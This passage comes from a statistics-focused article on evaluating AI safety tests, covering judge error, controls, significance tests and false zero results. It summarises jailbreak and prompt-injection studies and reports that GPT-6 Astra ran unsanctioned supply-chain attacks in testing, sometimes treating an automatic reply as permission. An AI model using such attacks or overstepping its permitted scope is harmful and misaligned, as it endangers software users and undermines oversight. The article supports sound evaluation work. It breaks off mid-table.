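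No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier found far more successes than the rubric did on translation, but none on fictional scenes, where the rubric found 56.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this result cautiously. They had no independent reference labels, so they can't calculate a TPR or FPR for any judge, and two judges may disagree because they define success differently. They didn't repeat the full experiment and make no claim of statistical significance. The paper also doesn't fully document which responses each judge received. Besides judging, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under Qwen3-30B's own scoring. Still, a gap of 93 percentage points over 150 cases is far too large to be explained by sampling error, and the 31 back-translations show that many of the responses behind the 96% figure did not give harmful help.

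In a separate experiment, they sent the 50 requests unchanged to Llama 2, 100 times each. With a single response per request, the model's success rate had been zero under all three judges. When a request counted as successful if any of its 100 responses passed, the rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the passing responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

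Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 50 attempts for about 40% of goals even when every attempt fails. Over 100 attempts, a false positive rate of 0.7% is enough to produce a reported success rate of 50%. Nguyen and colleagues read the responses themselves and put the success rate at about 42%, so the 50% is unlikely to consist only of errors. But they describe their reading as informal and subjective.

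### Scanners that disagree with themselves

Companies often measure attack success rates with automatic scanners, which send a large collection of attacks to a model and score the responses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner that relies mostly on rules such as keyword matching. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They then rescored the responses with a language model, Grok-4.1.

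The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another. Both sets covered the same responses, so none of the disagreement came from the models under test.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which judge was better. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89%. Garak's judges did better in four categories, so replacing all of them was slightly worse than replacing only 17. In the category with 97% disagreement, Garak's judge matched the reference on 2% of responses. Guessing would do much better on a yes-or-no question, so the two were probably applying different definitions of success.

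The 72% and 89% are rates of agreement with the reference, another language model that may share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. To check the reference, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives. That supports using it for a broad comparison, but it is weak evidence for any single category, since 200 labels across 25 categories is an average of eight each. Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, because their margin treats every disagreement as an error in the same direction, whereas false alarms and misses partly cancel.

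### Equal accuracy is not enough

Using the same judge for two systems seems fair, particularly if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show why it may not be. In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures determine the judge's error rates:

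| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more failures from system A and raises more false alarms about system B. Accuracy adds the two kinds of error together, while the measured failure rate depends on the difference between them. A larger test would not remove the false gap of 14 points, but would make it look more certain.

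Differences like this occur with real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also warn that attacks that add nonsense strings to a request may confuse the model into giving useless answers that look compliant, which would raise the judge's FPR for those attacks only.

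*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, applying two common judges to 5.27 million responses. The success rates the judges gave differed by as much as 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, even though all four models were derived from the same one. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

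The Rogan-Gladen correction removes this bias only if the tester estimates the error rates separately for each system. Labelling responses from one system and reusing the result for another is cheaper, but it can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5:

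| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points (−63.5 to 52.8) |

The wrong model scored higher on the raw verdicts, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

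Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim when the difference is small or varies between models. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3 points in the other direction.

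### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, human reviewers label a sample of responses from every system and every attack in the comparison, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues add that the sample should cover the languages and answer styles in the test, and that a report should state whether the reviewers knew which system or attack each response came from. The report should also explain how the reviewers settled disagreements, because human labels contain errors too.

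A human and an automatic judge can count similar numbers of failures while disagreeing about which responses failed. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares human and automatic verdicts on 300 responses, drawn evenly from ten languages and three models. People called 136 of them unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. With those totals, GPT-4o could have made 14 false alarms and no misses, or 64 false alarms and 50 misses. Only a table that pairs the two verdicts on each response can distinguish these cases.

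Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to expose a judge that fails badly, like the keyword matcher on translated requests, but it gives little information about missed failures when failures are rare. In the example with a true rate of 0.5%, 100 random responses would contain no real failure 61% of the time, and the tester would then learn nothing about the TPR.

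Reviewing the responses that the judge marked as failures is more productive. If people check all 244 and confirm 45, they remove the false alarms. The failures that the judge missed remain among the other 9,756 responses, and a sample of 100 of those would probably contain none. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, or nearly 290 responses. If there were that many, the judge would have caught only about 13% of all real failures. A tester can estimate the TPR with less work by giving the judge known failures, provided that they resemble the ones the system under test would produce.

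### Combining human and automatic labels

A tester who can afford a few hundred human labels could skip the automatic judge and have people label a random sample of responses. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both real failures and acceptable responses, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%. The range widens to 6–94% for a judge that is right 95% of the time, and to 1–99% for one that is right 99% of the time. Below about 85% accuracy, human labels alone are always more precise.

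This is a problem for safety tests, where true failure rates are often below 1%. In the running example, using 600 human labels on random responses to estimate the failure rate gives a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. Using the same 600 labels to estimate the judge's error rates instead gives a standard error of 0.66 points, however many responses the judge then scores. Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges on human preferences between chatbot answers and found none accurate enough to beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

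Prediction-powered inference avoids having to choose between the two. It starts from the human estimate and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which responses people happened to label:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in all responses − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose people find 3 failures in 600 random responses (0.5%), and the judge marks 15 of the same 600 as failures (2.5%). The judge marked 2.44% of all 10,000 responses, so the labelled sample contains slightly more suspicious responses than average, and the estimate should come down a little. A refined version of the method, called PPI++, chooses the weight *λ* that minimises the variance. Here *λ* is about 0.18, which gives an estimate of 0.49%. As the judge gets worse, *λ* shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

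The gain from PPI++ depends on the true failure rate. With the same judge and unlimited automatic verdicts, it cuts variance relative to the human-only estimate by about 16% when the rate is 0.5%, and by about 80% when it is 30%. In the second case, 600 human labels combined with the automatic verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 3,000 human labels alone.

PPI++ was also the best of the methods Fiedler compared. On the biology questions it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which was also outside its interval (5.9 to 23.7). PPI++ mainly requires the labelled responses to come from the same system and the same mix of requests as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, for example because the tester deliberately collected failures. The Rogan-Gladen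 correction can still be used with such a sample, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. A tester therefore has to decide which assumption is safer. For a new attack or defence, it is usually less safe to assume that the judge's error rates stay the same.

Another approach lets the judge withhold a verdict when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use labelled examples to set a confidence threshold, so that a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. If the judge's confidence is below the threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and any case that is still uncertain would go to a person. They tested this on factual questions, not attacks. One of their settings allowed errors in up to 20% of accepted verdicts, so wrong verdicts could far outnumber real failures if the true failure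 rate were 0.5%. The accepted cases are also the easier ones, so the tester still needs human verdicts on the declined cases to calculate a failure rate for the whole test.

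## Controls and comparisons

Suppose a developer tests a new defence with a known jailbreak, and 10 of 500 attempts succeed. People have read every response to confirm the count, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 2% per attempt. But when the developer runs the same jailbreak on the undefended system, only 15 of 500 attempts (3%) succeed, so about 97% of the attempts would have failed without any defence.

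The jailbreak succeeded 3% of the time on the undefended system and 2% on the defended one, so the defence seems to have stopped a third of the attacks that would have worked. Even that is doubtful, because a gap at least this wide would occur about 42% of the time if the defence had no effect. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% with 80% power would take about 3,800 attempts per system. If the jailbreak had succeeded 60% of the time on the undefended system, the same 2% would mean that the defence stopped 97% of the attacks that would have worked.

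The run on the undefended system is a control, a comparison that shows what the measured rate would be without the thing being tested.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same attack with the defence off | The attack was too weak to succeed anyway |
| The original request with no attack | The system would have complied without the attack |
| Benign tasks with the defence on | The defence blocks or breaks nearly everything |
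| Positive control: a case known to produce a failure | The test cannot detect failures |
| Negative control: a case that should produce no failure | The test reports failures that did not happen |

The second control matters most for claims about attacks. Chu and colleagues sent each of their 160 requests, some of which no policy forbids, both with and without a jailbreak. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the plain requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. A jailbreak that succeeds on 90% of requests in such a category has added little. A high compliance rate for plain requests is also a reason to read them, because they may not be harmful.

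Benign tasks are necessary because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The problem can be harder to see with agents. An attacker who wants an agent to send a file needs the agent's tools to work, so a defence that makes the agent worse at using its tools will lower both the ASR and the share of benign tasks it completes. A tester who measures only the ASR would wrongly conclude that the agent had become better at resisting attacks.

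For a positive control, the tester might run the attack on an older model that is known to be vulnerable to it. If the test records no successful attacks on that model either, the software may not be delivering the attack, or the judge may not recognise a success. This check is most important after a test in which no attack succeeded.

A negative control for an agent could be the same task without the attacker's instructions. The tester needs this control if the attacker's goal is something the agent might do anyway, such as sending an email. Other tests are designed so that false alarms are very unlikely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, the kind of agent hijacking that CAISI tested. The planted instructions told the agent to do something unrelated to its task, such as recording a specific blood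 pressure reading while booking a tutor. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used the right tool with almost exactly the right values, which would hardly ever happen by accident.

### Repeating the plain request

A control also needs as many attempts as the attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but took only one response to each plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, and the best jailbreak worked on 88% of the requests, plus or minus 4 points.

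Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the control with more attempts, sending the same 160 requests, unchanged, to the same model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on Llama 2, so repeating the requests worked better than many purpose-built methods.

The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses, but didn't measure this. The difference could matter because text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 is often garbled, and 50 attempts give a judge 50 chances to misclassify garbled text as an answer. Huang and colleagues built the classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues used, and had to filter out responses made up entirely of placeholder tokens because the classifier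 flagged them.

Sampling error is also about as large as the gap. The Wilson interval for 83% of 160 requests runs from 77% to 88%, so the published figures don't establish whether the best jailbreak beats repetition on this model. To find out, a tester would run both on the same requests, with the same number of attempts, the same temperature and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues think every new jailbreak scored on its best of many attempts should have to beat repetition. They also suggest a harder control, the Best-of-N method, which makes a random change to the request before each attempt.

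### A control arm in a biology laboratory

Controls are just as important when testing whether AI helps people do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. In one arm, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the safety filters off. The other 76, the control arm, could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices, including AI summaries in search engines.

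The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Without a control arm, the study would have reported only that four novices completed the work with AI help, and some readers would have credited the AI.

The control arm matters even more for interpreting the cell culture result. In that task, 55% of participants succeeded with the internet alone, far more than the researchers had expected, and 69% succeeded with language models. The AI can account for at most the 14-point difference, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059 in a one-sided test and about 0.10 in a two-sided one). Without the control arm, the 69% would look alarming, because people usually learn cell culture from a mentor.

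For the main outcome, the ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and an interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from −10 to +7 points. The trial is compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half, so it is not evidence that they make no difference.

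The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Participants with language models did better on less strict measures. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and in a Bayesian analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, they were an estimated 1.4 times as likely as the other participants to succeed on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62).

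The trial had other limits. Participants knew which arm they were in, though the people who scored their samples did not. Four people in the control arm admitted to occasionally using AI, which could hide part of an effect, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could do the whole project. It tested models from mid-2025, and later models are more capable.

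### Testing the difference between two rates

Kurakin and colleagues compared their own prompt injection attack with an older one from Prompt Siren, an open-source framework. They tested both against an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Their attack succeeded in 6 scenarios (7.5%) and the older one in 2 (2.5%), a difference that could be due to chance.

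Fisher's exact test starts from the total of 8 successes in 160 trials. If the attacks were equally good, those 8 would be a random draw from the 160, and the probability that exactly *k* of them belonged to the new attack would be

C(80, *k*) × C(80, 8 − *k*) / C(160, 8).

For *k* = 6 this is 10.6%. Adding the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one (8–0, 7–1, 6–2 and their mirror images) gives a *p*-value of 0.28, which means that two equally good attacks would produce a split at least this uneven 28% of the time.

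A report should give an interval as well as the *p*-value, because readers can't tell from the *p*-value alone how large the difference might be. The difference here is 5 percentage points, and the interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from −2.4 to +13.1 points, so the new attack could be much better than the old one or slightly worse.

Readers also can't check whether the two attacks had equal budgets. The new attack had 25 attempts per scenario, but Kurakin and colleagues don't state how many the older attack had. They do write that changing the older attack's number of turns did not seem to help.

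### When both systems face the same items

Fisher's test treats the two sets of trials as independent samples. When two systems answer the same requests, some requests are harder than others for both, and a paired analysis removes this shared variation.

In an invented test with 200 requests, system A fails on 30 and system B on 18. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. Matching the results request by request shows that both systems failed on 16 of them, only A failed on 14 and only B failed on 2:

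| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 16 | 14 |
| A passes | 2 | 168 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 requests on which the systems differed. If neither system was more likely to fail, each of these would be equally likely to be a failure by A or by B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would then be 0.4%, so *p* = 0.004. The totals of 30 and 18 failures are not enough to calculate *p*, because it also depends on how many failures the systems shared. With the same totals but only 6 shared failures, the split would have been 24 to 12 and *p* would have been 0.07.

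Miller recommends the same principle in a form that also works when each request gets several responses. The tester subtracts one system's rate from the other's on each request, averages these differences, and divides their standard deviation by √*n*. For anyone who has only the two standard errors and the correlation *r* between the systems' scores, the result is the same:

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B ).

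In the invented test, A's failure rate is 6 points higher than B's, with an interval of −0.3 to 12.3 points unpaired and 2.2 to 9.8 points paired. In one of Miller's examples, two models have standard errors of 0.7 points each and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.0 to 0.7 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions. He regards this as a gain in precision that requires no extra data, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

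Kurakin and colleagues' attacks faced the same 80 scenarios, so McNemar's test would be the right one. It needs the result for each scenario, which they did not publish. But the older attack had only two successes, so there are only three possibilities:

| Scenarios where both attacks succeeded | New attack only | Old attack only | McNemar's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
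| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |

None of them is significant at the 5% level. If the new attack had succeeded in 8 scenarios, including both of those where the old attack succeeded, the *p*-value would have been 0.03.

### Rates without denominators

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of how often OpenAI models carried out supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. It gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges in simulated environments, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and recorded whether they went on to attack outside software projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

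The article doesn't give the numbers of runs, so readers can't test the difference. If Astra and Sol had equally many runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Fisher's test then gives *p* = 0.006, and the confidence interval for the difference is 8 to 38 percentage points. But 7 attacks in 24 runs for Astra and 1 in 16 for Sol would round to the same percentages and give *p* = 0.11.

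*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper, mentions 26 samples with unsanctioned actions in one subset of the scenarios, so Astra must have had more than 24 runs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless Sol had very few runs. Runs of the same scenario are also more alike than independent runs, which would weaken the evidence somewhat.

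A real difference could still have several causes. Sol may have been less willing to attack or just less able to. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on its easiest set of real-world hacking tasks. If only completed attacks are counted, a model that tries and fails looks better behaved than it is. In a related test, Järviniemi and colleagues address this by reporting the share of runs that reached each stage of an attack, starting with stages before it had any outside effects. They also sorted the models' stated reasons for stopping into objections (the attack was out of scope or harmful) and practical obstacles, though they warn that transcripts often mixed the two and that some were hard to interpret.

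The models' behaviour also made their test conditions differ. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received that reply. AISI could measure the reply's effect by repeating Astra's runs with a reply that refuses permission.

The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In a test with hard or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. If Sol had the same number of tasks, the rates are 0.06% and 0.13%, and chance alone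 would produce a gap this large about twice in 10,000 tries.

These results don't contradict AISI's, because the tests put the models in different situations. Astra may break the rules less often in most work and more often when a hacking challenge gives it a reason to attack. Neither set of results shows that one of the models is safer in general.

### Equal budgets and equal conditions

The number of attempts can decide which of two systems looks safer. Kurakin and colleagues counted the scenarios in which their strongest attacker succeeded within 150 attempts and within its full budget of 320:

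| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |

Attack success rates are comparable only if the tests use the same number of attempts and the same attacker. If one developer tested Argon with 320 attempts and another tested it with 150, the second would report a success rate less than half as high. The success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts is 66% when Argon writes the attacks, but 27% when Gemini 3.8 Flash writes them.

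The best comparisons change one thing at a time. Kurakin and colleagues did this to test whether an attacker benefits from remembering what has worked. Argon attacked 3.8 Flash in two runs, both starting with no stored strategies. It succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it could not save new strategies and in 95% when it could. The runs were designed to differ only in this respect, so memory is the likely cause of the higher success rate.

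Most comparisons between published figures involve more than one change in conditions. Using an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, as the attacker, Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of their own scenarios, but in 7.5% of those in the AgentDojo comparison. Google's additional defences were off in the first test and on in the second, but they may not explain the whole drop. The scenarios also differed, the attacker's goals changed from harmless to explicitly malicious, and the budget fell from 150 attempts to 25. Repeating the AgentDojo test with the defences off and everything else unchanged would show how much of the drop they explain.

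Differences can also arise by mistake. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports how three OpenAI models did on AISI's hardest simulated network attack. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Even if Sol had only three runs, the difference between its results and GPT-6.2 Astra's would be highly significant (*p* = 0.002). But a setup error started both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended. If Sol did not have the same advantage, the comparison mixes the effect of the model with that of the starting position, and a *p*-value cannot separate the two.

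Settings that seem unimportant can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which measured ASRs fell as models produced longer responses. They suspect that the judge's error rate changes with response length, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also weak, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the different sets of requests. If a model complies with 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about hate speech, the hate speech requests may just be more blatant.

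A before-and-after comparison also needs a control. AISI rewrote its instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, then tested Astra again on a subset of the scenarios. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 4 of 49 samples, down from 26 before the change. The clearer instructions are a plausible reason for the drop. But if AISI chose the subset because Astra had misbehaved there, repeating the test with the old instructions would probably also have given a lower rate, since extreme results partly reflect luck. Running both sets of instructions on new samples would distinguish the effect of the instructions from luck.

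### Many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 tests between systems with the same failure rate will show a significant difference by chance. A developer who compares each of 20 useless defences with the undefended system therefore has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. Comparing every pair in a group quickly increases the number of tests. The prompt injection competition with 13 models has 78 possible pairs. If all the models were equally vulnerable, about four pairs would still differ significantly.

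The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 defences, each comparison must have *p* < 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false difference below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect, so the developer needs more trials or fewer candidates.

Hong and colleagues limited the problem of multiple comparisons by registering one main outcome before the trial began. Cell culture was one of four secondary tasks. Among the participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the others (*p* = 0.025). This result misses the Bonferroni threshold for four tests, which is 0.0125. The analysis also leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed sessions. If the AI affected who stayed, the remaining groups are no longer a random split.

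Picking the best of several results is a comparison, even if the report gives only that result. Luck makes the best of many defences or attack variants look better than it is. If ten versions of a defence all leave the true ASR at 10%, and each is tested once on 100 goals, the lowest measured rate will average between 5% and 6%, so a useless defence can appear to have nearly halved the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some papers report the score of the best of many attack templates on the same requests used to select it. They also found that "Top-1" refers to the success rate of the best single template in one paper and to the share of requests with at least one success in another. Both figures tend to rise with the number of options tried.

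When a developer tunes a defence over ten versions and picks the best one, measuring that version again on new requests removes the selection bias from its score. But the control has to go through the same selection. If the rival is untuned, part of the gap between the two may come from the tuning.

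## When a defence stops every attack

If none of 50 attacks gets past a defence, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 6%. That bound is valid only if the test would have recorded any failure that occurred. A faulty test can report zero failures for even a weak defence, and running more attacks would not reveal the fault.

### Two explanations for the same zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation given the result. It multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

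Suppose a tester begins with three possibilities. The defence may be ordinary and fail 10% of the time, it may be excellent and fail 0.1% of the time, or the test may be broken and unable to record a failure. After 50 attacks and no failures:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of 0 in 50 | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent defence | 5% | 95.1% | 0.0476 | 47% |
| Broken test | 5% | 100% | 0.0500 | 49% |
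| Ordinary defence | 90% | 0.5% | 0.0046 | 5% |

The result nearly rules out an ordinary defence, but an excellent defence and a broken test are still about equally likely, because they were equally likely before the test and either would produce a clean result.

Running ten times as many trials barely helps. After 500 trials without a failure, the probabilities are 38% for an excellent defence and 62% for a broken test. Separating the two clearly would take thousands of clean trials, which would be evidence against an excellent defence, because even an excellent one should fail about five times in 5,000. The probability of an excellent defence peaks at 48% after about 70 clean trials, then falls. If an excellent defence never failed, the odds between it and a broken test would stay even however long the test ran.

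*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) works out the same effect for police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. In a badly run line-up, witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper also notes that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

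A positive control can quickly distinguish an excellent defence from a broken test, which thousands more trials of the defence could not do. Suppose the same attacks are known to succeed 60% of the time on the undefended system, and the tester runs ten of them there. A working test has a 99.99% chance of recording at least one success, while a broken one would record none. A single recorded success therefore rules out a broken test and raises the probability that the defence is excellent from 47% to 91%. If all ten attempts fail, the test is almost certainly broken.

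The control only rules out faults that would also affect the undefended system. If a fault appears only when the defence is on, for instance because the defence returns its answers in a format the judge can't read, the control will pass even though the zero is false. The tester can check for this by inserting a known harmful response after the defence and confirming that the judge counts it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the priors:

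| Prior: excellent / broken / ordinary | After 0 in 50: excellent / broken / ordinary |
|---|---|
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 47% / 49% / 5% |
| 5% / 1% / 94% | 76% / 16% / 8% |
| 5% / 20% / 75% | 19% / 80% / 2% |
| 1% / 5% / 94% | 15% / 78% / 8% |
| 20% / 5% / 75% | 78% / 20% / 2% |

In every row, the test barely changes the ratio of excellent defences to broken tests. A developer with a mature, well-checked test can therefore trust a result of zero successful attacks more than a developer with a new test can. The conclusion also depends on the assumed failure rate of an ordinary defence. If that rate is 2% instead of 10%, an ordinary defence stops 50 attacks in a row 36% of the time. With the priors from the first row, an ordinary defence is then still the most likely explanation, at 77%, and more trials would be useful.

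Nobody knows how many safety tests are broken, but 5% is a reasonable guess. When Erez and colleagues rescored the output of a popular attack scanner, the new verdicts differed from the scanner's on more than half of the responses in 6 of 25 attack categories.

### A zero that is too clean

The judge's error rate provides another check, which takes no extra work. A judge with a false positive rate of 2% should wrongly flag about ten of 500 harmless responses. The chance that it flags none is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. So even if a defence stopped all 500 attacks, the judge's raw count should not be zero. A zero suggests that the judge never ran, that it received empty text, or that its verdicts were not included in the final count.

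The check needs several hundred responses, because with only 50 the same judge would raise no false alarms 36% of the time. The check also depends on how well the tester knows the judge's false positive rate. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 of 500 labelled responses, its true false positive rate could be as low as 1.1%. At that rate, the chance of no flags in another 500 responses would be 0.4%, which is still low enough to justify investigating.

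False alarms may also be rarer on some kinds of response than on others. If the defended system answers every attack with the same one-line refusal, a judge that makes mistakes on long, ambiguous answers may raise no false alarms. The tester can find out by reading a few dozen responses. For a judge that almost never raises false alarms, such as a rule that looks for an exact password, a count of zero is normal and the check is useless. To show that such a judge works, the tester has to run it on known failures.

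If people review the flagged responses and remove the false alarms, the report should give both the number flagged and the number confirmed. "Ten flagged, none confirmed" is better evidence than "none flagged" because it shows that the judge was running.

### How false zeros arise

Some attacks never reach the model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to hijack an email assistant, in which the organisers recorded how far each attack got. In the first phase, people submitted about 371,000 emails, and the assistant's search retrieved 362,000 of them. The defences missed 180,000 of those. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 7,200, and about 3,000 led it to send the right text to the right address. The attack success rate of under 1% thus combines failures at five stages (retrieval, detection, sending, address and text). If the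 search had retrieved none of the emails, the success rate would have been zero whether or not the defences worked.

An attack can also reach the agent but have no realistic chance of success. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a defence called Progent on a small open-weight model in settings simulating a bank, a chat service and an office workspace. In the workspace, no attack succeeded, with or without the defence. Suspecting a fault, they examined one run and found that the planted instruction had reached the agent, which ignored it and answered the user's question. When they asked the agent directly to carry out the six attack goals, it managed three. The zero success rate was genuine, but it wasn't evidence that Progent worked, because there were no successful attacks for it to stop.

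A defence can stop attacks by breaking the system it protects. One defence in the email competition, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. When the assistant had to read many emails at once, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3, a small open-weight model, with Spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the complicated formatting, and regard the results with GPT-4o-mini as more realistic.

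A defence that refuses everything also scores zero, and some zeros come with a smaller loss of useful work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed filters between an agent based on GPT-4o and its tools, and tested them on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
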